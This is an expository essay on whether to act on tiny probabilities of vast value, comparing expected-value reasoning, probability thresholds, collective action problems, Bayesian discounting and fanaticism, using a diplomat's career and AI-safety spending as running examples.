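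In the very unequal version, the average is about nine times the median because a few people achieve most of the total. Someone who has no idea how good she will be can reasonably use the average, since she might be one of those few. Someone who has done ordinary work in the field for five years should use a figure closer to the median.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to estimate a lower limit on the expected value of his own career choice. He was a first-year university student and assumed that his career would last only about 3.6 years before AI could do the work. Adjusted for inexperience, this would add 1.7 years of research to the field's total of about 15,000 years. He also assumed that each doubling of the total removes 5% of the risk, that the baseline risk is 0.75%, and that 30% of his contribution would not have happened without him.

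Multiplying these inputs gives a chance of about 2 in 100 million. Hazem estimates that the career does as much good as donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for every $4,000, which would save 3,400 lives. Divided by the 90 billion present and future people he counts, that implies a chance of about 4 in 100 million, roughly twice what his stated inputs give. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

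In May 2026 Hazem added a correction saying that he had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to a group of forecasters called Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% would raise the chance to roughly one in a million. He now endorses the original calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a doubling of research removes, and Hazem took his figure of 5% from a comment on an online forum. Readers also pointed out that he had left out the possibility that safety research does more harm than good.

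The figures in the microdoom table are about 250 to 14,000 times as large as the 2 to 4 in 100 million from Hazem's original inputs, even though both are for the same kind of work. The two estimates for a vote in Pennsylvania differed by only a factor of four. Forecasters can check election models against past results, but there is no record of averted existential catastrophes to check these estimates against.

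### The dispute over "nontrivial" probabilities

Some people think these uncertainties hardly matter as long as there is a modest probability that the optimistic figures are right. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, almost regardless of what is true in the other 99% of cases. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that people use it to defend bold claims without offering new evidence for them.

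One such claim is that AI and biological threats pose a large existential risk in the near future and that people can do a good deal to reduce it. The optimistic estimates of one person's chance assume something like this. Another claim is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which says that existential risk is unusually high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time. This matters because preventing a catastrophe is less valuable if another one will probably follow soon.

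Thorstad's first argument is that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. If we gave that a 1% probability, preventing it would look urgent. The sensible response is to say that the carols are wildly implausible, rather than to invent an equally extreme possibility on the other side. Thorstad would happily give them a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

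Thorstad adds that very low probabilities are normal for specific claims about the distant future. Many of these claims contradict each other, so most must be improbable. The strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis combine several claims, about how high the risk is now, how soon and how far it will fall, and how long it will stay low. The combination is less likely than any one of these claims, and he doesn't think it's obvious that its probability is anywhere near 1%.

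Even for someone who accepts the move once, repeating it greatly reduces the expected value. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the diplomat's net change in risk is worth 2 billion lives. Suppose this depends on several independent claims, each 1% likely to be true, and that she achieves nothing if any of them is false. With three such claims, her career is worth 2,000 lives, still more than the 500 she would save in the health job, but with four it is worth 20.

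Chappell replied in a comment that Thorstad had misread him, since he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works and had not tried to defend it as an estimate. Thorstad had earlier called the case for the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive", and Chappell argued that the hypothesis could still be probable enough to matter. Chappell had also made an exception for possibilities that are cancelled out by an equally credible opposite, but he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

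Chappell is right that "inconclusive" doesn't mean "negligible", but a probability of 1% still needs support, as Thorstad rightly says, just as 50% would. Another commenter noted that they seem to disagree mainly about how likely the hypothesis is, and would side with Chappell if Thorstad gives it a probability below about 1 in 10,000.

One of Chappell's critics uses gravity to show how a small, carelessly assigned probability can badly distort an estimate. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the distance between them raised to the power of −2. Suppose a child who doesn't know this gives a 93.3% probability to −2 and splits the rest equally between −20 and −200. The child's probability-weighted average is about −9, far from the correct value even though the child gave that value almost all of the probability.

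The diplomat has the same difficulty estimating her own chance. Suppose she has two models of how diplomacy works. In one, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 10,000, and in the other it is 1 in a billion. If she gives the optimistic model a probability of 1%, her overall chance is about 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. If she instead gives that model a probability of 1 in a million, her overall chance is slightly more than 1 in a billion.

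## Whether to count one person's chance or the whole effort's

Suppose 1,000 people are each thinking of becoming diplomats, and each would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one in ten million. If their contributions add up, together they would lower it by one in ten thousand. Now suppose they all ignore chances below one in a million. Each of them, deciding alone, would take the health job. But a foreign ministry deciding for all of them by the same rule would send them into the diplomatic service, because one in ten thousand is well above the threshold.

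The jobs and their effects are the same in both cases. If we count only people alive today, the 1,000 diplomats would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 800 each, compared with 500,000, or 500 each, in the health jobs. So someone who maximises expected value gives the individual and the group the same advice, and the conflict comes from the threshold.

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin uses this conflict to argue against thresholds. A threshold could imply that one person with a probability *x* of a giant payoff should avoid a project, but that 100 people with a probability of about 100*x* should go ahead with it. He finds this weird and thinks we need a better answer to Pascal's mugging. A defender of thresholds could try to remove the conflict by saying that the group should avoid the project too, but if contributions kept adding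 up, a million such people would have a one in ten chance, which is too large to call negligible.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to a journal, had already criticised the idea that utilitarians should ignore very small chances and therefore have no reason to vote. He used an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting was worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting, or more than $5 if voting cost the equivalent of $10. Parfit accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one in a million chance of killing one person, but not that it is irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about the same chance of killing a million.

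In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) extended the example to engineers who all ignore chances of one in a million or less. Each component in a reactor might then have a one in a million chance a day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the engineers would run this risk a million times every ten days. The chance of a catastrophe in those ten days would be about 63%, even though every engineer had followed the rule.

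### Large efforts and small shares

Yudkowsky makes a related point in defence of work on existential risk. If a large effort can only succeed or fail, each additional dollar or hour can change its chance of success only slightly. He thinks the comparison with Pascal is fair only if the whole effort's chance of success is tiny. He would not join a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

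He is right that the size of a share depends on how we divide the effort. Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, and a $1 donation by 1 in 100 trillion. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would dismiss any donation of less than $100 million, even if ten thousand people were each about to give $100,000 and together lower the risk by 1 in 100,000.

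But a good chance that the whole effort will succeed doesn't show that one more person would help, because the effort might be just as likely to succeed without her.

### Kosonen's dilemma

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), asks whether ignoring small chances undermines longtermism and considers three ways it might. The paper is also a chapter of her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022).

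One objection is that existential catastrophes are too improbable to worry about. She replies that the risk in the next century is above any reasonable threshold for ignoring it. Another objection is that the future looks enormous only because of improbable scenarios such as space settlement. But by her figures, work on AI safety would do more good than bednets even if we expected humanity to last only 265 years. We would have to expect humanity to last 900,000 years for pandemic prevention to do more good than bednets, and 600 million years for asteroid detection.

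The third is that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. Kosonen's example is a donor with $10,000, who could lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion through AI safety or by 1 in 50 trillion through pandemic prevention. If she ignores chances this small, she should buy bednets instead.

Kosonen replies with a story about an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Five million defence systems could fire at it, each with an independent one in a million chance of stopping it. If all of them fire, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will succeed. But if every operator ignores chances of one in a million, none will fire, because firing has a small cost, and the asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth.

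All the operators want the same outcome and follow the same rule, and the result is a disaster they could almost certainly have prevented. Kosonen uses Parfit's term *Each-We Dilemma* for a case in which, by a theory's standards, each person does better but the group does worse. She argues that people who ignore small chances can avoid these dilemmas only by asking whether the whole group has a chance worth considering. They could lower their thresholds until the dilemmas disappear, or they could reason as if one person faced everyone's choices in turn and ignore none of the chances if the total chance is above the threshold.

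Kosonen concludes that longtermism holds up whether or not people should count the group's chance. If they should, that chance is large enough to matter, since spending $1 billion on AI safety could plausibly lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If they shouldn't, ignoring small chances leads to disasters like the one in the asteroid example and is itself implausible.

The first half of this argument depends on the threshold. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so someone who accepts his figure could ignore the whole $1 billion effort. The second half assumes that a rule is implausible if everyone does badly by following it. A defender could say that the rule is meant to guide only one person at a time, but that is hard to accept in the asteroid case, because the operators have no conflicting interests that could explain their failure.

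Counting the group's chance doesn't strengthen the case for paying Pascal's mugger. If a billion people all pay the same mugger, he is no more likely to have magic powers, so the chance that any of them will receive the reward hardly rises. The operators' chances add up because one system can hit when another misses. The diplomats are in between. They would work on different crises, but many of them may fail at once if diplomacy can't restrain a leader determined to fight.

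It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading towards many inhabited planets, each with a single defence system that has a tiny chance of working. If all the planets fire, at least one will probably survive. If the people on each planet count only their own chance, they are all allowed to ignore it. But if they must count everyone's chances together, what they should do depends on whether strangers in distant galaxies face the same choice. If the group is large enough, they might never be allowed to ignore a small chance.

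### The one-shot objection

Critics of long shots object that one person can't choose for a whole group. The diplomat controls only her own career, and the other 999 people may all take health jobs whatever she does. If they do, the effort with the one in ten thousand chance never takes place.

They also object that she can't repeat the gamble. An insurer with a million customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, expects about 1,000 claims. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is only about 32, so the insurer can predict its costs quite accurately. Nobody can pool the risk of human extinction this way.

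A commenter on Wiblin's post agreed that expected values make sense only in aggregate, but argued that the aggregate can be many people instead of many attempts by one person. He thought the relevant group was everyone who could do the work and might hear about it, not just Wiblin's 100 people.

However, a large group can still be very likely to achieve nothing. The 1,000 diplomats would make no difference in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The insurer's customers die or survive separately, but the diplomats are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If the baseline risk is 1%, even a perfect effort by everyone alive would have a 99% chance of changing nothing. The asteroid story avoids this problem only because the collision is almost certain without a defence.

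Some people reply that buying life insurance is also a one-off gamble, and a reasonable one, even though the buyer will probably get nothing for his money this year. But money is usually worth more to a family that has just lost an income, so the policy can be worth buying even though he pays more than he expects to get back. Most people who compare charities by lives saved, however, think the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. So the example shows that acting on a small chance can be reasonable even once, but it doesn't justify giving up 500 certain lives for the diplomat's chance.

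### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Part of the reluctance to take long shots may come from a fear of having worked for nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish the desire that the world be better from the desire to be the person who makes it better. In one of their examples, Jacinta and Abdullah are passing a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to rescue the child, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do it herself. This may fulfil her desire, but it is worse for the child.

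In another of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but her money might have only a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference, so she is tempted to give it to a global health charity. People in her position often say that they are averse to risk. To explain her preference for the health charity, Evie has to be averse to the risk that her own gift achieves nothing. Aversion to risk in how well the world goes would not explain it, since that could well be a reason to protect the world from extinction.

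This kind of aversion can make a group do worse by its own standards. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. With their figures multiplied by ten, each safe project saves 20 people but also does harm as bad as one death, so it is worth 19 lives. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving 40 people or nobody. The risky projects are linked so that if both donors choose them, exactly one will succeed.

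A risky project saves 20 lives on average. If Rio and Renzo are averse enough to achieving nothing, each will still choose the safe project, and together they will do 38 lives' worth of good. If they had both chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved 40. They share a goal and know all the probabilities, so the worse result comes from each donor's concern about his own contribution.

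The same thing can happen with smaller chances. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 research projects will succeed and save a million people, but nobody knows which. If 1,000 scientists each take a different project, together they are certain to save a million people, although each has a 99.9% chance of saving no one. If each instead takes a job that is sure to save 500 people, together they will save 500,000.

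The existential case differs because the whole group might also achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues note that people can avoid a result like Rio and Renzo's if they are averse to risk in what they achieve *together*, though it is unclear why the group should include only those people rather than everyone. The 1,000 diplomats could therefore agree that a one in ten thousand chance is too small, and all take health jobs. They would save fewer lives in expectation, but they wouldn't be giving up a result that was certain to be better.

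A person might also want her life to be meaningful, and feel that it would not be if her sacrifice made no difference. Monton gives this as a reason why altruists need not maximise expected value in such cases. Greaves and colleagues answer that if someone finds meaning in benevolence, it seems incoherent for her to seek it through preferences that work against benevolence. This is a good answer to someone who says she only wants to help, but it is less effective against a diplomat who admits that she also wants to see some results before she retires. Her wish is understandable, but it is a reason about her own life and doesn't benefit the people she might have saved.

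### When the others may not act

If the diplomat doubts that other people will join her, the effect on her chance of being decisive depends on how their efforts combine.

| How the efforts combine | Her chance if the others act | Her chance if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Contributions add up, as with the 1,000 diplomats** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| **One success is enough, as with the five million defence systems** | 1 in 150 million | 1 in a million |
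| **All ten members of a team are needed, and they succeed if all take part** | 1 | 0 |

Doubts about the others make no difference in the first case. In the second, they are a reason to act, because an operator's shot matters only if all the other systems miss. In the third, they can be a strong reason not to act. If each of her nine colleagues has a 90% chance of taking part, independently of the rest, her chance of being decisive is 39%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to 1 in 512. Someone who maximises expected value only has to estimate her chance given what the others will probably do.

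The collective view is harder to apply. Suppose the diplomats ignore a group's chance if it is below one in a million, and count only people who join. Each should then join if she expects at least nine others to join. If they all expect this, they will all join, and if none of them expects it, they will all stay out. Yet each person's effect on the risk is one in ten million in both cases.

Kosonen leaves open whether the others must actually act or only face a similar choice. If facing it is enough, the diplomat must consider her chance even when she is sure she will be the only one to join. She might then have to give up 500 lives for a chance that the rule was meant to let her ignore.

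Parfit argues that a person's duty to contribute depends on what she has reason to believe. In his example, people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Each should contribute if she has good reason to believe that the group will help the men, and will help them most if everyone contributes. But someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add her pint, because it would only make another pint overflow. On this view, the diplomat needs good reason to believe that enough people will join, but not so many that she would be superfluous.

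*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the diplomat is very similar to the other 999 people, her decision to join is evidence that they will join too, even though it doesn't cause them to. Kosonen points out that this could justify acting on the group's chance. But this reasoning applies only if the others reason as she does. If she has good grounds to think that they will choose differently, her decision is little evidence of what they will do.

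## Whether the payoff and the direction of the effect are known well enough

Someone can accept expected value as a decision rule and still doubt the numbers that go into it. The value at stake is at least as uncertain as the diplomat's chance of making the difference, and she may also be wrong about whether her work would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

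Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity lasts another ten million centuries. Preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure all those lives, because another catastrophe may follow. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord, to calculate how much this matters. In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century brings the same total risk of extinction, *r*.

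If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the next one. It survives the next century with probability 1 − *r*, the next two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of surviving this century is therefore

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* ÷ *r*.

With a risk of 20%, that is only five centuries' worth. Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*, so the expected gain is

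*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of gaining five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of gaining 50. Both are worth half a century. Even someone who removed all of this century's risk would gain humanity only one century on average.

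The diplomat's net change in risk is an absolute amount, not a fraction of the existing risk, so her expected gain is that amount multiplied by *v* ÷ *r*. The more dangerous the world is, the less her work is worth. If we keep Bostrom's billion lives per century but set the risk at 20%, her reduction of 2 in ten million is worth 1,000 lives instead of 2 billion. This is still twice what she would achieve in the health job, but a small error in her estimate could reverse the comparison.

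Making later centuries more valuable raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first, then lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 times the present century. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in *every* century would also achieve surprisingly little. With no growth in value, it would be worth five ninths of a century.

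In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the highest of their estimates, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, because humanity will probably die out long before the million years are over. If we also assume that the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100 per year of life saved.

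### Safety after a dangerous period

The main reply is the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, after which it can expect about 1,000 more. The gain is roughly

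0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 centuries,

compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. The table gives the gain for other assumptions, with the dangerous period including the present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1%** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
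| **0.1%** | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **0.01%** | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

The payoff is large only if the period of danger is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she has good reason to spend heavily on protecting herself, since she may live a long life afterwards. If it lasts for a year, her chance of surviving is about 1 in 10³⁵, and she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

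The fall in risk also has to be steep. Suppose risk falls slowly, from 1 in 5 this century to 1 in 6 the next, then 1 in 7, and so on. Surviving this century would then be worth about 73 centuries, even if humanity could last for ten million. That is more than five, but far below Bostrom's figure.

One reason to expect such a fall in risk is that humanity might become wiser, as Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague, and he doubts that the changes they have in mind are large enough. For example, humanity might unite, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population. A world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as the government of one of these countries, so reducing the risk would be at most about twenty times as important to it.

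He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that uses its resources well will spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. The model also assumes that resources go where they do the most good. In practice, each country would rather let the others pay to protect the world.

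*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether it is sensible to start by assuming a constant risk. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur for as long as we are exposed to them, but others may arise only once. If humanity develops superintelligent AI and survives the transition, it may not have to face that risk again, and it will never face the risk if such AI is impossible.

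Uncertainty about the rate of extinction matters too. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, half the optimistic figure. The longer the period, the more this average depends on the lower rate.

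On this reply, there is therefore a 5% or 10% probability that *something*, such as a benevolent AI or the settlement of space, will make humanity safe in the long run. If surviving this century would give humanity a 5% chance of being safe for all of Bostrom's ten million centuries, the diplomat's net change in risk is worth at least 100 million lives. Later risks then cut her expected gain by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of two million under a constant risk of 20%.

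A reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, and was told it was a subjective judgement. Even at 0.5%, the diplomat's effort would be worth 10 million lives, but Thorstad would want an argument for the 0.5% as well.

### Pulling extreme estimates towards the ordinary

A calculation that implies a project is a million times better than other good projects may have gone wrong. Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) argues for this caution even when an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Before looking at an estimate, we should have some idea of how much good a project usually does, called a *prior*. We should then combine the estimate with the prior, giving the estimate less weight the rougher it is.

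He illustrates this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site gives every beer ten imaginary extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer is a safer choice despite its lower raw average.

For charities, Karnofsky uses a prior shaped like a bell curve. Let its mean be 0 and its standard deviation 1, so that one unit is the usual spread in how much good an action does. If an estimate of *X* has an error whose standard deviation is also *X*, the adjusted value is

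*X* ÷ (*X*² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Past a certain point, the more someone promises, the less we should expect. This is an answer to Pascal's mugger that doesn't ignore small probabilities, because Karnofsky still wants to maximise expected value and only disputes how to calculate it.

But the result depends heavily on the prior. In a bell curve, the probability of a value more than 100 standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, so anyone who starts with this prior is practically certain, before seeing any evidence, that no project is that good. Evidence that some health programmes are many times better than others suggests a heavier tail than a bell curve has.

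A *Cauchy distribution* also has a single central peak but much heavier tails. If half of all values lie between −1 and 1, about one in 314 is above 100. The table gives the adjusted value of several estimates under the two priors.

| Estimate and its error | Bell-curve prior | Cauchy prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **100, error of 100** | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| **10,000, error of 10,000** | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
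| **100, error of 10** | 0.99 | 98 |

The estimate in the last row, 100 with an error of 10, is fairly precise, but someone with the bell-curve prior would still discount it by 99%, while someone with the Cauchy prior would accept nearly all of it. A very rough estimate shrinks a great deal under either prior, though in the first row it shrinks about a hundred times less under the heavy-tailed Cauchy prior.

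The Cauchy prior is only one possibility, and we don't know how heavy the true tail is. Karnofsky admits that it isn't clear which projects to compare a charity with. For a deworming charity, the prior could come from other deworming charities, from health charities, or from everything people do to help others. The diplomat would find it harder to choose a comparison group, since nobody has a list of past careers with their effects on existential risk. She should also avoid applying her prior twice. If she chose cautious inputs because the result otherwise looked too good to be true, she has already applied some of it.

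Adjusting an estimate for error is most useful as a reason to look for better evidence. Karnofsky points out that someone who takes every estimate at face value would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if her wild guess was that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Someone who adjusts for error would want to know where the guess came from.

### The leverage penalty

With the Cauchy prior, an estimate of 10,000 was worth no more than an estimate of 100. The leverage penalty, which some people apply to the mugger's claims, has the same effect. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version in which the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ.

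The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this. If one person can decide the fate of 10ⁿ others, nearly everyone is one of the others. So before you know anything about your own position, you should think it very unlikely that you are the person who decides.

The main objection to the penalty, which Yudkowsky discussed in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), is that it can override almost any evidence, as the mugger's hole in the sky illustrated. If physicists discovered a way for people today to create room for 10¹⁰⁰ lives, someone who applied the penalty could never believe them.

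Smaller penalties are less of a problem, because ordinary evidence often overcomes long odds. The chance that a randomly chosen person is your brother may be one in 8 billion, about the same as guessing 33 coin tosses in a row. But if you saw him on a train in a foreign city, you would recognise him within seconds.

The diplomat's case is closer to this. If there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, the penalty sets her chance of deciding whether they exist at 1 in 10¹⁶. Her own estimate is 2 in ten million, which is 2 billion times higher. But she knows that she is one of the 8 billion people alive now, before nearly all of those lives begin, and this alone raises her chance to about 1 in 8 billion. To reach 2 in ten million, she would have to be 1,600 times more likely than the average living person to be the one who decides. That would be her chance if she belonged to a group of about 5 million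 people who were each equally likely to be that person and no one outside it could be, and an official who works on nuclear crises might well belong to such a group.

A defender of the penalty can answer that living so early in such a long future would itself be a remarkable coincidence, so humanity may have a much shorter future than Bostrom supposes. This moves the doubt back to the size of the payoff, but it gives the diplomat no reason to think she has no influence on whether people alive today survive.

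### Efforts that do harm

Suppose a career has a 1.2 in a million chance of averting an existential catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance of causing one. On net, it lowers the risk by 0.2 in a million, a sixth of what someone who counted only the successes would expect. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is actually 1.3 in a million, the career does more harm than good on average.

Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 1.2 in ten million from 1.3. However, many of the errors change a person's chance of preventing a catastrophe and her chance of causing one by the same factor. If she has a tenth of the influence she thought, both chances are a tenth as large, but she still does more good than harm. To judge the direction of her effect, we need only estimate how likely her work is to help rather than harm if it makes a difference. That likelihood is about 55% if the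 two chances are 1.2 and 1 in ten million, and 75% with the diplomat's original chances of 3 and 1 in ten million.

Good intentions don't guarantee a figure above 50%. Thorstad gives the example of research into deflecting asteroids, which could help protect the Earth. Ord and others think it would be a bad idea, because large asteroids on a collision course are extremely rare, and people who wanted to mine asteroids or use them as weapons could use the same technology to send one towards us. People also disagree about which AI safety projects make a catastrophe more likely. The diplomat might negotiate a treaty that reduces stockpiles but leaves one side more tempted to strike first.

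The risk of harm is also a problem for anyone who gives small chances less weight. If she ignores a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, she should also ignore a 1 in a million chance of preventing one, and then she can't use the size of the stakes to justify her career.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Besides the risks the diplomat can imagine, her choice will have an enormous number of effects that she can't. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. The bandit has killed everyone else in a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she is an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that if an act's rightness depends on all its consequences, we have hardly any idea which acts are right, because the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

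A natural answer is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no reason to think that the woman's descendants would include a tyrant rather than someone who stopped a tyrant. Lenman doesn't accept this answer, because having no evidence either way differs from having evidence that the two are equally likely. Greaves (2016, *Cluelessness*) thinks the answer works in cases like this one, which she calls *simple* cluelessness. For any story about how sparing the woman leads to disaster, there is a matching story about how killing her does, and the evidence favours neither.

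This covers the diplomat's accidental effects on who is born, which are therefore no reason for or against joining the service.

Greaves thinks other cases involve *complex* cluelessness, where we have real reasons on both sides, but they don't mirror each other and we can't say how they balance. Her main example is giving out malaria nets. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population. A larger population might put pressure on resources or speed up economic growth, and parents who lose fewer children may choose to have fewer. Each of these claims has its own evidence, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

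Similarly, smaller arsenals might make a nuclear war less destructive, but they might also make leaders less afraid of starting a conventional war that could escalate. It would be odd if the two effects had exactly the same probability, but the diplomat may feel that any figure she picks for the difference is made up.

We could describe her uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Suppose she thinks her work could reasonably do anything from raising the risk by 1 in a million to lowering it by 2 in a million. If we count only people alive today, her expected gain is between −8,000 and +16,000 lives, and she can't say whether that is better than saving 500 people for certain in the health job. She still couldn't say if the health job saved 600. If the two options were exactly equal in value, the extra hundred lives would make the health job better, but here the range is too wide for them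 to decide the comparison.

Someone might reply that she should average over the possibilities. Preventing a nuclear war is surely more likely to be good for the distant future than bad. Even if she gives only modest weight to the view that we can predict this much, the average still favors prevention, because nothing counts against it. This reply is persuasive for large and obvious harms, but less so for a particular treaty. It also assumes that she can give weights to the different views, which people who feel clueless deny.

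Cluelessness isn't a reason to prefer the health job either. If the patients she saves have children and grandchildren, her effect on the distant future is as hard to predict as it would be if she became a diplomat. She knows that the health job saves about 500 people in the near future, so to compare the two careers on equal terms, she could look only at what the diplomatic career would do for people who are already alive.

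### Counting only people alive today

If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe saves 8,000 lives in expectation, sixteen times as many as the health job. This comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about future generations, so it holds however dangerous later centuries are, and someone who sees no value in creating new people can accept it. A ratio of sixteen is also easier to believe than the ratios of a million or more that we get by counting everyone who might ever live.

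The comparison gets closer if we count years instead of lives. Suppose the health job saves young children who would each live another 60 years, which adds up to 30,000 years of life. Suppose also that the catastrophe would happen 25 years from now. Some of today's people would have died by then and the rest would be older, so each person alive today would lose about 20 years on average. A one in a million reduction in risk would then save 160,000 years of life, a little over five times as much as the health job. The diplomat's reduction of 2 in ten million would save 32,000 years, about the same as the health job.

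Counting only people alive today also matters for donors. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so on this figure a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy bednets. She should give to AI safety instead if she thinks $1 billion would lower the risk by more than about 1 in 32,000.

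The work might still do harm. If a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe comes with a 0.8 in a million chance of causing one, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8,000 to 1,600, and the two careers are again almost equal in expected years of life saved.

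## Whether any consistent rule can refuse long shots

The rules for ignoring small chances all had awkward results. Some philosophers argue that nobody will find a better one, because any rule that refuses every extreme long shot breaks a principle that is very hard to give up. Others argue that a rule that accepts every long shot with a good enough payoff also breaks such a principle.

Their dispute is about fanaticism, which Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defines by comparing two options. The safe option has value *v* for certain. The risky option has value *V* with probability ε, and value zero otherwise. Fanaticism is the thesis that for every ε above zero and every finite *v*, some finite *V* is large enough to make the risky option better.

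We fix the sure good and the probability first, then look for a payoff. A fanatic therefore only has to agree that some payoff would be large enough for the gamble to beat the sure good, and she doesn't have to accept any particular long shot.

A person can be a fanatic without maximising expected value. Suppose someone would give up saving one life for certain to take a one in a billion chance of saving many, but only if the chance were of saving more than 10¹⁸ people. She requires a billion times as many lives as someone who maximises expected value, but she is still a fanatic if, for every probability above zero, there is some number of lives for which she would take the chance.

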